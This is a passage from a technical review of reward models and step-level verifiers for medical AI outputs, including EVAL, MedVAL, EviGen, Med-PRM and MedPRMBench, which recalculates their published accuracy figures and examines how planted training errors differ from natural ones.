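Giuffrè and colleagues also used the reward model for best-of-K selection, with candidates drawn from answers that experts had already graded. They tested K = 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 and report that accuracy improved consistently as K increased. They chose K = 5 for the main analysis to balance accuracy against computation.

| Temperature | GPT-4, retrieval: single answer | Best of 5 | GPT-4o, fine-tuned: single answer | Best of 5 |
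|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.2 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.893 | 0.903 |
| 1.2 to 1.6 | 0.510 | 0.549 | 0.650 | 0.796 |
| Above 1.6 | 0.121 | 0.240 | 0.043 | 0.093 |
| Overall, as published | 0.511 | 0.559 | 0.529 | 0.598 |

The article's abstract gives the overall improvement as 8.36%, which is the figure for GPT-4o. But a rise from 0.529 to 0.598 is 6.9 percentage points, or a relative increase of 13.0%. The journal article and the thesis, which reprints the results, both give 8.36%, so the group does not seem to have corrected it.

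The weighting of the three bands may explain the mismatch. The published overall figures for GPT-4o are close to plain averages of the bands, which count the two temperatures above 1.6 as much as the six below 1.2. If every temperature counts equally, accuracy rises from 0.67 to 0.73, a relative gain of about 8.1%, or 8.4% with the slightly different baselines in the article's text. The 8.36% may therefore be correct for equally weighted temperatures, although the averages printed next to it appear to weight the bands equally. For GPT-4, weighting the temperatures equally reduces the relative gain from 9.39% to about 5.9%.

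With either weighting, most of the gain comes from temperatures at which the models often fail. When all temperatures count equally, the six temperatures below 1.2 contribute only a tenth of GPT-4o's improvement and a seventh of GPT-4's.

The percentages for the highest temperatures are also easy to misread. Selection improved GPT-4's accuracy there by a relative 98.35%, from 12.1% to 24.0%, so about three out of four selected answers were still wrong. The abstract of Giuffrè's thesis states that "rejection sampling reached 98%" at high temperatures, which sounds like an accuracy of 98%.

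Giuffrè and colleagues call the result a partial rescue. They suggest that high temperatures could help a model reason about complex cases, which would make a filter that made those temperatures safer valuable. But the paper they cite for this is about sentence embeddings, and their own data show no sign of such a benefit. With selection at the middle temperatures, GPT-4o reached 79.6%, well below the 89.3% it reached with a single answer at lower temperatures.

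### Why selection gained only one point below 1.2

Selection raised accuracy only from 89% to 90.3%, far less than the reward model's own error rates suggest it should have. The reward model rejects 34% of answers in the low band of the external test. If each of the five answers were right or wrong independently of the others, and the reward model's mistakes were independent too, it would reject all five only 0.5% of the time. Otherwise, selection would keep an accepted answer. Accepted answers are 98% correct, so accuracy should have risen to about 98%, provided that the highest-scoring answer is at least as reliable as other accepted ones.

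A likely reason, though this is an inference, is that errors cluster by question. Each question has 60 answers in this band, so the 84 wrong answers could all come from two questions, one that GPT-4o always gets wrong and another that it gets wrong 40% of the time. Selection couldn't help with the first, because all five candidates would be wrong. Even a perfect verifier could improve results only on the second, raising overall accuracy by at most 24 / 780, or about 3 percentage points.

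Low temperatures make this worse because the candidates vary less. At a temperature of 0, the model gives almost the same answer every time, so there is little to choose from. Answers vary more between 1.2 and 1.6, which would explain why GPT-4o gained almost 15 points there.

Clustering could also have made the reward model look better at finding errors than it is. If most answers to a question are wrong, the model can learn to give every answer to that question a low score. It would then reject most wrong answers, as it did, but still be unable to pick the right answer out of five to the same question. As with ColBERT, comparing the scores of right and wrong answers to the same question would show whether this happened.

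### The same 13 questions every time

All 10,010 answers in the training set and the two tests respond to the same 13 questions, so the external test covers a new answering model but no new questions.

The reward model was trained on 550 graded answers to the transfusion question. It could have learned from them that an answer with "7 g/dL" is usually good and one with "9 g/dL" is usually bad. That would be useful, since embedding similarity can easily miss the difference. But it might not help the model grade answers to a question on acute pancreatitis, or even to another question about bleeding.

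How much this matters depends on the purpose. If a hospital wants to put the same 13 questions to every new version of a model, the reward model doesn't need to handle other questions. The main obstacle is then that grading strictness varies between answering models. If the hospital wants to check answers to whatever its doctors ask, it needs evidence from new questions.

### Results on the trainees' questions

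The only such evidence comes from the 117 questions that physician trainees asked during simulations. Giuffrè's thesis reports that the reward model agreed with the graders on 26.5% to 88.9% of these, across all 27 configurations at a temperature of 0.8. The table shows a selection of these configurations. The share of correct answers equals the agreement a program would get by calling every answer good.

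| Configuration | Answers to trainee questions judged correct | Reward model agrees |
|---|---|---|
| o1, retrieval | 88.0% | 88.9% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 84.6% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4, retrieval | 80.3% | 85.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, fine-tuned | 72.6% | 45.3% |
| GPT-4, baseline | 70.1% | 76.9% |
| GPT-3.5, retrieval | 51.3% | 76.9% |
| Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned | 26.5% | 26.5% |

The reward model learned something that generalizes. In 18 of the 27 configurations, including all nine baseline models, it agreed with the graders more often than marking every answer good would have. Its largest advantage was for GPT-3.5 with retrieval, a configuration that also supplied training data. Averaged over all 27, however, the advantage is small, at 65% agreement compared with 59%. For eight of the nine Llama 2 configurations, marking every answer wrong would have agreed with the graders more often than the reward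 model did.

The reward model had the most difficulty grading fine-tuned models. Of the nine fine-tuned configurations, it beat the program that accepts everything in only two and did worse in six. It also rejected many of fine-tuned GPT-4o's correct answers in the external test.

The thesis doesn't report these figures separately for correct and wrong answers, but we can calculate minimum error rates from the totals. Fine-tuned Llama 2 13B gave 31 correct answers and 86 wrong ones, and the reward model disagreed with the graders on 86 of the 117. Even if it rejected all 31 correct answers, it must have accepted at least 55 of the wrong ones, or 64%. For fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, it rejected at least 32 of the 85 correct answers. A clinician could not rely on a filter with error rates like these, though a hospital would be unlikely to choose either Llama model today.

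Of the two configurations from the main tests, GPT-4 with retrieval had slightly lower agreement on the new questions than on the 13 expert questions at the same temperature (85.5% versus 89.2%), while fine-tuned GPT-4o had higher agreement (82.1% versus 73.1%). Both models answered most of the trainees' questions correctly, so a reward model that accepted nearly every answer would also have had high agreement. Without separate agreement figures for correct and wrong answers, we can't tell how many of GPT-4o's 18 wrong answers the reward model caught.

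The trainees' questions are also an uneven test. They all concern upper gastrointestinal bleeding and arose from five standardised scenarios. Some ask only for a fact about the patient, such as age or a laboratory value, whereas none of the 13 training questions do. The answers were somewhat harder for people to grade too, as the two gastroenterologists disagreed on 9.5% of them.

It is still unknown whether choosing the best of five answers would improve responses to new questions. The published totals show only one graded answer per configuration for each trainee question, and this method needs five.

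### The group's own caveats and the released model

Giuffrè and colleagues acknowledge that a gap remains between the reward model's grades and human ones on the trainees' questions. They do not claim that the model would perform as well on entirely different clinical questions. Other conditions may have less standardised guidelines, more complicated decisions, or judgements harder to grade systematically. They also note that a simulation only approximates clinical work, and that they did not record how doctors reacted to the answers or whether the answers changed their decisions.

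Anyone can test the reward model, because the group has released it on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. ZachariahPang uploaded it as *medical_reward_model*, a 1.32 GB file small enough for an ordinary laptop. No other group seems to have published a replication or an independent test of it.

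## Learning to spot errors that were planted in clinical text

EVAL's reward model needed thousands of answers graded by experts. Some researchers avoid this grading by taking a text they believe is correct and having a language model insert errors in known places. Labeling the sentences then takes almost no work, because the researchers already know which ones are wrong. The method, which the benchmark MedPRMBench also uses, depends on the planted errors resembling the ones models make unprompted.

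Most of these verifiers check whether a text is faithful to a source, such as a conversation or a patient's record. This is easier in one respect than judging medical advice, because the source shows what the text should contain.

### Dividing a clinical note into steps

Some clinics have a language model write the medical note from the conversation between doctor and patient. In *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained a process reward model to check the "assessment and plan" part of the note. This part lists the patient's problems and what the doctor intends to do about each.

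In mathematics, a step is usually one line of working. Clinical notes have no such unit, so the group defined one with help from physicians. The name of each problem is a step, because insurers and other clinicians rely on the problem list. Each sentence under a problem is also a step, and another step follows the last sentence to check whether anything is missing from that problem. The note ends with a step for missing problems and one for overall quality. Without the steps that check for missing content, a note could score well by leaving things out.

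The training data came from 1,272 synthetic conversations. Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 wrote a reference note for each in a format that a panel of internists recommended. Clinicians who reviewed notes by language models had identified three common kinds of error: wrong facts, invented content and unhelpful vagueness. Gemini Pro 1.5 generated examples of each kind for every conversation. Examples in its prompt included changing "left" to "right" and a one-month follow-up to a six-month one. Physicians in the group inspected the results.

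The group then swapped these errors into the reference notes and created a fourth kind, incompleteness, by deleting sentences or whole problems. This produced 9,680 damaged notes with almost five errors each on average. In the best version of the training data, the group paraphrased some of the correct sentences so that unfamiliar wording alone would not reveal an error.

The reward model is LLaMA-3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. It was trained on conversations followed by notes, with a marker after each step labeling it "correct" or "incorrect". A step's score is the probability the model gives to the "correct" marker. The best version learned to predict both the note's words and the markers. Training on the markers alone worked much worse.

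To score a whole note, the group multiplied the scores of its steps:

note score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

A note's score is the product of its step scores, so a single step scored 0.01 keeps the note's score at or below 0.01. Longer notes also tend to score lower, since ten steps at 0.95 give 0.60 and twenty give 0.36.

### Finding planted errors and choosing the note physicians prefer

Wang and colleagues ran their two main tests on 80 conversations, using notes from LLaMA-Clinic, a different model from the one that wrote the training notes.

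| Task | Process reward model | Gemini Pro 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the reference note from among notes with planted errors | 98.8% (79 of 80) | 93.8% (75 of 80) |
| Pick the note physicians preferred out of three | 56.2% (45 of 80) | 50.0% (40 of 80) |

The reward model also beat GPT-4o and two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini. On physicians' preferences, o3-mini came closest.

In the first test, the group planted errors the same way as in the training data. If the damaged notes again had about five errors each, the reward model could miss most of them and still pick the right note. The result shows that the reward model detects this kind of damage in another model's writing, but not how often it would catch a single error.

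The reward model did much worse on the second test, which had no planted errors, though guessing would have scored only 33%. Its lead over Gemini, which scored 50%, was five of the 80 conversations, and the 95% confidence interval for its score runs from about 45% to 67%. The group also compared 14 training recipes and reported the one that did best on these same conversations. At least eight recipes scored below Gemini, so the lead could disappear on new conversations.

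The lead also depends on note length. Taking the nth root of the product, which removes only the advantage of having fewer steps, lowers accuracy from 56.2% to 50.0%, the same as Gemini's. Physicians may well prefer concise notes, but a verifier that gains accuracy by favouring them is not necessarily better at finding errors.

Nine physicians also judged notes for 40 other conversations in a blinded study. LLaMA-Clinic wrote 2,000 notes for each conversation, and different versions of the reward model each selected one. The physicians preferred the notes selected by versions that had scored well in the two tests. Because the study compared versions of the reward model only with each other, it doesn't show whether physicians would prefer the selected note to a random one or to one that Gemini selected.

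The group also tried collecting preferences from obstetricians and emergency physicians, who often disagreed with the internists about how long a note should be and whom it should address. The published results use only internists' preferences.

### MedVAL: errors of graded severity

In *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025) used a method called MedVAL to train models to compare an output with its source and assign one of four risk levels. Expert review is unnecessary at level 1, optional at level 2 and required at level 3, while an output at level 4 should be rewritten. Levels 1 and 2 count as safe.

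GPT-4o prepares the training data. For each source it writes a damaged output, following an instruction that sets the amount of damage d at 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. The clean version is an existing reference output or, if there is none, another output from GPT-4o. GPT-4o then grades both versions on the same scale, giving c for the clean one and g for the damaged one. The group measures how well these grades fit the instruction:

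consistency = 1 − [c² + (g − d)² + (g − c − d)²] / 6.

They keep a pair if its consistency is at least 0.9. Suppose the instruction asks for moderate risk (d = 0.67) and GPT-4o correctly gives the clean version a 0. If it grades the damaged version 0.33, one level too low, the consistency is 0.96 and they keep the pair. If it also gives the damaged version a 0, the consistency falls to 0.85 and they discard the pair. The filter kept 1,131 of 2,000 examples.

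The model being trained learns GPT-4o's grades, even where they differ from the requested level. This removes the need for physicians' labels, but GPT-4o's mistakes affect the training. If GPT-4o overlooks a moderate or severe planted error, the example drops out of the training data, and if it overlooks a mild one, the example stays in, labeled "no risk".

For the test set, 12 physicians graded 840 outputs from language models on six tasks:

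- answering questions about medication (135)
- condensing patients' questions (120)
- summarising X-ray findings (190)
- rewriting radiology conclusions for patients (190)
- translating hospital summaries into Spanish (120)
- turning conversations into an assessment and plan (85)

The last three tasks did not appear in training, though the group had trained on a related task of simplifying X-ray findings.

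The medication task is the closest to grading medical answers, because the source is only a question and the verifier has to rely on its own knowledge. MedVAL raised GPT-4o's F1 score on this task from 0.598 to 0.695, counting all four risk levels. On the X-ray summaries, the trained GPT-4o's risk grades had a correlation of 0.83 with the physicians' grades, compared with 0.14 for the embedding measure BERTScore. This supports the doubts about using embedding similarity to judge single answers.

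### What the rise from 66% to 83% means

Aali and colleagues report that average F1 for telling safe from unsafe outputs rose from 66% to 83%. They mention ten models in their abstract, but the averages cover only the five they trained.

| Model | F1 before | F1 after | Unsafe outputs caught before | Unsafe outputs caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.153 | 0.809 | 96.0% | 56.0% |
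| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.688 | 0.804 | 65.1% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.800 | 0.823 | 64.3% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.809 | 0.855 | 80.7% | 83.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.858 | 0.849 | 86.1% | 90.6% |

Llama 3.2 3B accounts for almost four-fifths of the rise. Without it, the average goes from 79% to 83%.

The two right-hand columns are based on the assumption that the article reversed its labels for sensitivity and specificity. It defines sensitivity as the share of unsafe outputs caught and specificity as the share of safe outputs accepted. For the untrained Llama 3.2 3B, it reports a sensitivity of 0.086 and a specificity of 0.960. Physicians judged 44.4% of the outputs unsafe, so accuracy should be about 0.57 with the labels as printed and 0.47 with them reversed. The published accuracy is 0.474, and the other rows also fit the reversed labels.

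The published F1 therefore measures how well models find safe outputs, and a program that marks everything safe would score 0.71. Average F1 rises from about 0.71 to 0.77 when calculated for unsafe outputs instead. Llama 3.2 3B initially rejected almost everything. After training, it was far more useful overall but missed 44% of the unsafe outputs.

The 8% improvement for GPT-4o is on a different measure, F1 across the four risk levels. This rose from 54.5% to 58.7%, a gain of 4.2 percentage points, or 8% in relative terms, that was not statistically significant. GPT-4o's F1 for classifying outputs as safe or unsafe fell slightly. After training, it caught more unsafe outputs but also rejected more safe ones, which may be worthwhile when a missed error could harm a patient.

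The claim that GPT-4o is non-inferior to a single expert is based on the 90 of 840 outputs, 15 from each task, that more than one physician graded. The researchers took the majority grade as correct and compared GPT-4o's F1 with that of one physician picked at random for each output. Non-inferior meant that GPT-4o was unlikely to be more than 5 percentage points worse.

The comparison favours the physician, because the physician's own grade counts towards the majority. That makes GPT-4o's result more impressive, but it is somewhat surprising given the model's F1 of only 58.7% on the full set and the physicians' high agreement with each other (Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure, was 0.848). Measures of agreement can give credit for near misses that F1 counts as errors, which may explain part of the difference. Two of the tasks had only two physicians, who have no majority when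 they disagree. Aali and colleagues caution against taking the result to mean that GPT-4o is generally equivalent to experts.

MedVAL's evidence is stronger than a test scored against planted labels because physicians graded the outputs. But the group generated each test output with one of the four damage instructions, drawn at random and worded as in training, so these were not ordinary model outputs either. The models often departed from the instructions, so the test set mixes requested errors with errors the models made on their own. Physicians found no risk in 36.7% of the outputs, although only about a quarter of the instructions asked for text without meaningful errors.

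Aali and colleagues argue that the models learned more than the style of the planted errors because they also improved on tasks outside the training data, but those tasks used the same instructions for planting errors. On MEDEC, a separate benchmark of errors in clinical notes, accuracy rose from 58.0% to 63.3% for GPT-4o and from 53.3% to 54.4% for GPT-4o mini.

### EviGen's check on a model's reasons

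EviGen uses long medical records to estimate a patient's risk of a future outcome, such as death within a year, and writes a rationale that quotes the records. In *EVIGEN*, Li, Burre and colleagues (2026) adapted the method for clinical notes to check these rationales step by step. They used GPT-4o mini to plant five kinds of error, including changed values, invented claims and citations to the wrong document.

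The verifier reached an AUROC of 0.978 on planted errors, so it would score a randomly chosen correct step higher than a randomly chosen step with a planted error 97.8% of the time.

To test the verifier on natural errors, the group had Llama 3.1 70B write ten rationales for each of 300 patients. The verifier ranked each set of ten, and a prompted judge then decided whether each rationale's reasoning was faithful to its quoted evidence. Rationales ranked last passed 42.3% of the time, compared with an average of 54.1% for the other nine ranks.

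The verifier was much less useful for picking the best rationale. Its top choices passed 56.7% of the time, compared with an average of 53.0% across all ten ranks, and its second choices did better, at 60.3%. The judge's mistakes may have obscured the differences, since no clinician labelled the errors. Li and colleagues call the verifier a preliminary screening tool.

| Verifier | Main test | Evidence on text without planted errors |
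|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Errors planted by the training method | Physicians' preferences among three notes, and a comparison of the reward model's own versions |
| MedVAL | Physicians' grades of outputs with requested and natural errors | No separate test |
| EviGen | Errors planted by GPT-4o mini | A prompted judge's verdicts on 3,000 rationales |

### A wrong dose and a missing warning

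One of the notes that Wang and colleagues reproduce is for a patient with neck strain after a car accident. It prescribes 600 mg of ibuprofen every six hours. Suppose the doctor had also told the patient to stop taking it if their stomach hurt, because of an ulcer last year. (The ulcer is invented for this example.)

A planted error might change the ibuprofen dose in the note to 800 mg. The verifier can detect the error by comparing that one sentence with the conversation, which directly contradicts it.

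A model writing the note unprompted might give the correct dose but leave out the warning about the ulcer, and every sentence in the note would still be true. To notice the problem, a verifier would have to recognise that the warning matters for this patient, unlike the small talk and details of the crash that the note rightly omits.

Wang and colleagues train the reward model to catch omissions by deleting sentences from reference notes written by Gemini. But they can delete only what Gemini included. If Gemini had left out the ulcer warning, the training data would label its note complete, and the reward model would learn to accept the kind of omission it should catch.

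EviGen has the same weakness, because its correct examples are rationales written by a language model, with every step labelled correct. When Li and colleagues ran 22 automatic checks on EviGen's mortality rationales, between 35% and 48% failed at least one, depending on the model that wrote them. Unless the group removed these rationales from the training data, it contains some natural errors labelled as correct. MedVAL reduces this risk by having GPT-4o grade the clean version too, though GPT-4o may miss its own mistakes.

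### How planted and natural errors differ

The mix of errors seems to differ between datasets. In MedVAL's test set, fabricated claims made up 45.7% of the errors that physicians marked and missing claims only 14.0%. In Wu and colleagues' test of medical advice, most of the severe errors were omissions. Advice and summaries are different tasks, but a verifier trained mostly on added falsehoods could be poor at detecting missing advice.

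In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) studied the mistakes models make when they rewrite hospital notes without being told to add errors. The main problem was that models misread clinical context. A model might, for example, turn a disease the doctor wanted to rule out into a diagnosis. Models also confused timing, got measurements wrong and fabricated claims, and these errors are closer to the ones the other groups planted.

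*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that the same prompted judge scored 0.939 on false statements the researchers had constructed and 0.827 on errors physicians had curated for MEDEC. The researchers also tested omission detection on real notes from commercial vendors. Detections and false alarms both rose steeply, so the error rates from the planted test did not carry over to these notes.

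The judging system also found more facts missing from real notes, an average of 2.0 per note compared with 1.1 in the planted test. Changing the standard for what counts as a reportable problem moved the share of notes with one from 27.8% to 96.5%. A verifier trained on deletions learns the standard of whoever wrote the reference notes, and that standard may be much stricter or looser than a clinic's.

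Planted errors may still be useful for choosing between verifiers. After the researchers reset the cut-offs for real notes, a judge with an improved prompt still found more omissions than a simpler judge, with half as many false alarms. Clinicians need to label ordinary model outputs to estimate how many errors a verifier will miss in practice. The survey *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) calls training on synthetic text and testing on real text the field's most trustworthy measure, but finds that few studies do it.

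## Scoring each step of a medical argument

A language model can reach the correct diagnosis through an argument that includes an invented finding. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedPRMBench*, give an example of an argument that correctly concludes with a diagnosis of immature teratoma, a rare tumour. Step 5 cites a result for alpha-fetoprotein (AFP), a protein that some tumours release into the blood, but the case description contains no such result. Steps 8 and 9 repeat it.

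The AFP result is a planted error, but models also invent findings unprompted. The diagnosis can still be correct because it usually rests on several findings, and the real ones may be enough to identify it. A verifier that checks only the final answer would give this argument full marks. A doctor who read it might think the patient had already had an AFP test and not order one.

A process reward model could give step 5 a low score without lowering the scores of the sound steps. Training such a model requires experts to label every step, which takes them far longer than judging only the conclusion.

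### Labelling steps with an open book

Researchers in mathematics often generate step labels automatically. They cut an argument off after a given step and have a model finish it several times. The step's "soft" label is the share of completions that reach the correct answer, and its "hard" label is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise.

This method can penalise a sound step because the model fails later. *Med-PRM* (Yun, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) describes an exam question about a woman with an overactive thyroid, bulging eyes and double vision. The first two steps of a model's argument summarise her signs and correctly point to thyroid disease. Later steps wrongly attribute her eye problems to an overactive sympathetic nervous system. A medical expert judged the first two steps correct, but both received soft labels of 0.125 or less because the model rarely reached the right answer from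 them.

For their own process reward model, Med-PRM, Yun and colleagues retrieved passages from guidelines, textbooks and research literature for each question. They then gave a large language model the passages, the question, the correct answer and the argument, and it marked each step right or wrong. In the thyroid case, one passage described double vision as a sign of the autoimmune eye disease of Graves' disease. Like the expert, the model marked the first two steps right and the last two wrong.

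The labels come from a language model prompted to judge each step using reference material and the correct answer. Labeling the whole dataset cost less than $20. To check the labels, the researchers had medical experts annotate 180 steps from 30 arguments and calculated how strongly each kind of label correlated with the experts' annotations.

| Questions | Med-PRM's labels | Soft labels | Hard labels |
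|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Hard (model right less than 10% of the time) | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.31 |

One would expect the advantage on hard questions if the older labels suffer from failed endings. But each row covers only three questions, so the exact values could easily change with different questions.

### From plus and minus to a score

Med-PRM is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that Yun and colleagues trained on these labels. Most of the questions came from MedQA, a collection based on the US medical licensing exam. After each step, the model compares two possible next tokens, a plus for "correct" and a minus for "incorrect". If their raw scores are z₊ and z₋, the step's score is

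p = exp(z₊) / (exp(z₊) + exp(z₋)).

For example, raw scores of 2 and −1 give a p of 0.95. Training uses the same cross-entropy loss as EVAL's reward model, summed over the steps.

The score of the whole argument is its lowest step score. One bad step therefore gives the whole argument a low score, as it also does when the step scores are multiplied together, which is how Wang and colleagues scored clinical notes. The number of steps affects the lowest score less than it affects the product.

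Med-PRM also uses retrieved passages when it grades new arguments. The search query combines the question with one of the arguments. During training, that argument always had the correct answer. The correct answer to a new question is unknown, so the query includes an argument picked at random. If that argument is about the wrong disease, the search may return passages about that disease.

### How much Med-PRM raised exam scores

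The group had language models write 64 arguments for each exam question and compared three ways of choosing the final answer. Majority voting takes the most common answer and needs no verifier. Best-of-K selection takes the answer from the highest-scoring argument. Score-weighted voting adds up the scores of the arguments for each answer and takes the answer with the highest total.

Majority voting, best-of-64 and weighted voting can each select a different answer. Suppose 30 arguments reach answer A with an average score of 0.5, 24 reach B with an average of 0.7, and 10 reach C with an average of 0.4, but one of the arguments for C has the highest score of all, 0.99. Majority voting selects A, best-of-64 selects C, and weighted voting selects B, because B's scores add up to 24 × 0.7 = 16.8, compared with 15 for A and 4 for C.

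This table shows accuracy on MedQA, in per cent, for three models with 8 billion parameters. UltraMedical and Meerkat are medical models.

| Model writing the arguments | Single argument | Majority of 64 | Best of 64 | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 68.79 | 74.86 | 76.98 | 78.24 |
| UltraMedical | 67.51 | 75.63 | 76.42 | 79.87 |
| Meerkat | 66.65 | 76.04 | 79.95 | 80.35 |

Yun and colleagues emphasise the gain over a single argument, which reaches 13.7 points for Meerkat. But about two-thirds of each gain comes from majority voting, which doesn't require Med-PRM. Using the verifier to weight the votes adds between 3.4 and 4.3 points over majority voting, which is still a useful gain for a small model and a cheap dataset.

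The group also fine-tuned Llama on the arguments that Med-PRM scored highest. The accuracy of Llama's individual arguments fell from 68.79% to 67.22%. The fine-tuned model outperformed the original only when the arguments were combined, reaching 79.18% with weighted voting.

Open-ended diagnosis is closer to clinical work because the model has no options to choose from. On simplified cases from the AgentClinic benchmark, best-of-K selection with Med-PRM improved accuracy by 11.8 points over a single attempt and by 4.9 points over majority voting. Gemini 2.0 Flash, prompted as a judge, graded each diagnosis as correct or incorrect.

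These results don't measure how often Med-PRM scores a single step correctly. Exam scores rise whenever the verifier ranks arguments with correct conclusions above the others, even if it scores their individual steps incorrectly.

### A benchmark with 113,910 labelled steps

MedPRMBench tests step grading directly. Its test set has 6,500 questions, each with one correct argument and one containing planted errors. The arguments contain 113,910 labelled steps in total. The errors fall into 14 types. Seven come from a benchmark for mathematics, two are medical adaptations and five are new, including missed safety checks and invented information.

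Zheng and colleagues took questions from seven medical datasets and kept those that GPT-4o mini got wrong at least half the time. Just over half of the test questions came with reasoning written by experts, and language models wrote the reasoning for the rest. Three language models then inserted the errors, and a program compared the original and altered texts to find which steps had changed.

Eighty-six physicians from top-tier Chinese hospitals reviewed the results, and a second physician checked almost every review. They found errors in the supposedly correct reasoning in 12.2% of reviews, and in 17.7% of the reviews where experts had written that reasoning. This is a high rate, given that researchers who plant errors usually assume the original text is sound.

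To measure agreement, two physicians independently reviewed each of 1,000 cases with expert-written reasoning. They agreed on 84.7% of 5,763 steps, with a kappa of 0.69. Both started from the same proposed labels and could accept them unchanged, so they might have agreed less without those labels.

The final labels also depend on language models. A physician's correction entered the dataset only if at least two of three models supported it, and the group dropped 1,600 of 14,981 cases under this rule. Some of these corrections may have been wrong, but the rule also removes cases where a doctor noticed something the models missed. GPT-5.4 was one of the three models and was later tested as a verifier, so the remaining labels may favor it slightly.

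### What the PRMScore rewards

The benchmark's main measure, PRMScore, is the average of two F1 scores. One treats wrong steps as the target and the other treats correct steps as the target:

PRMScore = ½ × F1(wrong steps) + ½ × F1(correct steps).

Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, on separate questions prepared in the same way. The trained model's F1 scores of 82.5 and 90.8 average to a PRMScore of 86.65, which they report as 86.6%. A program that accepts every step scores 38.5%, because its F1 for wrong steps is zero.

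These results cover only the arguments with planted errors.

| Verifier | PRMScore | Wrong steps caught | Correct steps accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the benchmark's data | 86.6% | 75.7% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 75.4% | 79.0% | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, prompted | 73.7% | 82.5% | 69.1% |
| Med-PRM | 56.1% | 83.8% | 39.9% |
| QwQ-32B, prompted | 39.0% | 85.7% | 15.9% |

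GPT-5.4 had the highest PRMScore of the 20 prompted models. Med-PRM caught more wrong steps than GPT-5.4, but it also rejected 60% of the correct ones. At that rate, a clinician reviewing an argument with ten correct steps would have to check about six false alarms.

Med-PRM rejects steps that score below a fixed cut-off of 0.5, so a lower cut-off would accept more correct steps. It may rank arguments reasonably well despite rejecting correct steps, because best-of-K selection and weighted voting use the scores directly, without a cut-off.

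### Why 86.6% and 75.4% are not comparable

The trained Qwen3-8B learned from 13,740 arguments made by the same process as the test arguments, with the same kinds of planted error and the same review. GPT-5.4 received only instructions. The 11-point difference therefore partly reflects how familiar each model was with the benchmark.

GPT-5.4 caught slightly more of the wrong steps than the trained model, but it scored lower because it rejected 25.7% of the correct steps, compared with 4.8% for the trained model. Some of these rejections may come from treating errors that carry over into later steps differently from the benchmark. If step 3 contains a mistake and step 4 builds on it, a strict reader might reject both, while the benchmark may count only step 3 as wrong. Training on the benchmark's labels teaches a model which of these steps to reject.

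The wording of a step alone also predicts some of the labels. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on TF-IDF word counts and showed it one step at a time, without the question or the rest of the argument, so it could not reason about the patient. Even with correct and wrong steps matched for length and position, the classifier reached a PRMScore of 67.6% and an AUROC of 0.752, where chance would be 0.5.

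In another test, the group replaced each question with an unrelated one and left the arguments unchanged. A verifier that compares the argument with the patient's case should then reject many of the steps, but the trained model gave the same verdict on 96.7% of them. On steps with errors that ignore the patient's circumstances, such as an adult dose for a child, 96.6% of its verdicts stayed the same. A verifier can find some of these errors without the question, because the argument often restates the case. But the invented AFP result is an error only because the case description doesn't contain it, so a model that barely uses the description is likely to miss it.

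Some evidence suggests that the trained model learned more than patterns specific to one dataset. Without further training, it ranked fourth among ten process reward models on each of two mathematics benchmarks, although the other nine had been trained on mathematics. On one of these benchmarks, its score rose from 10.8 before the medical training to 55.3 after it. A Llama model with the same training scored slightly higher than Qwen on MedPRMBench, at 87.2%, but only 25.2 on that mathematics benchmark, so a high score on familiar data did not predict performance on other data.

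### Missing prerequisites and missed safety checks

The trained model's success varies greatly with the type of error. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Type of error | Wrong steps | Caught | Missed, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing prerequisite | 1,124 | 53.4% | 524 |
| Wrong medical fact | 7,248 | 67.2% | 2,377 |
| Missed safety check | 1,900 | 68.8% | 593 |
| Invented information | 3,888 | 86.4% | 529 |
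| Wrong number or calculation | 904 | 97.5% | 23 |

An argument with a missing prerequisite might recommend a CT scan with contrast dye without mentioning a check of the patient's kidney function. One with a missed safety check might recommend a high dose of an anti-inflammatory painkiller for someone on warfarin, a blood thinner. Detecting these errors, like detecting omissions from clinical notes, requires knowing what should have been there, and it remains difficult for the verifier even though the training data included these error types.

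Wrong facts are less conspicuous in the percentages but account for the most misses by far, because they are so common in the benchmark.

Training on examples of a given type of error helps models catch it. Zheng and colleagues compared models trained with and without arguments containing a given type of error, keeping the total number of training examples equal. Including missed safety checks raised their detection rate by 20.2 points, and including missing prerequisites raised theirs by 7.4. The false alarm rate on error-free arguments also rose, by 1.6 and 1.3 points respectively. PRMScore changed by 0.57 points in the first case and hardly at all in the second, so someone who looked only at PRMScore would have missed both improvements.

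### What the physicians' review added

The group also trained Qwen3-8B on the automatic labels alone, without the physicians' corrections. They trained each version three times and averaged the results.

| Training data | Wrong steps caught | Error-free arguments with at least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Without physicians' review | 70.1% | 5.6% |
| With physicians' review | 76.7% | 2.1% |

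Physician review raised the detection rate for wrong steps by 6.55 percentage points and cut false alarms on error-free arguments by more than half. One likely reason is that physicians corrected mistakes in the reference reasoning, which the automatic labels count as correct.

Part of the improvement may come from a closer match between training and test labels, since the test labels went through the same review. The result would be more persuasive if it held for errors that models made unprompted, and Zheng and colleagues say it still needs to be tested on a physician-annotated set of such errors.

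### Picking one argument or weighting the votes

The trained model is much better than Med-PRM at finding planted errors. Zheng and colleagues tested whether it is also better at choosing among arguments, using the same three 8-billion-parameter models and again 64 arguments per question. The questions came from MedQA and from MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance exam questions. As with Med-PRM, an argument's score was its lowest step score.

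| Model and exam | Majority of 64 | Best of 64 | Weighted vote |
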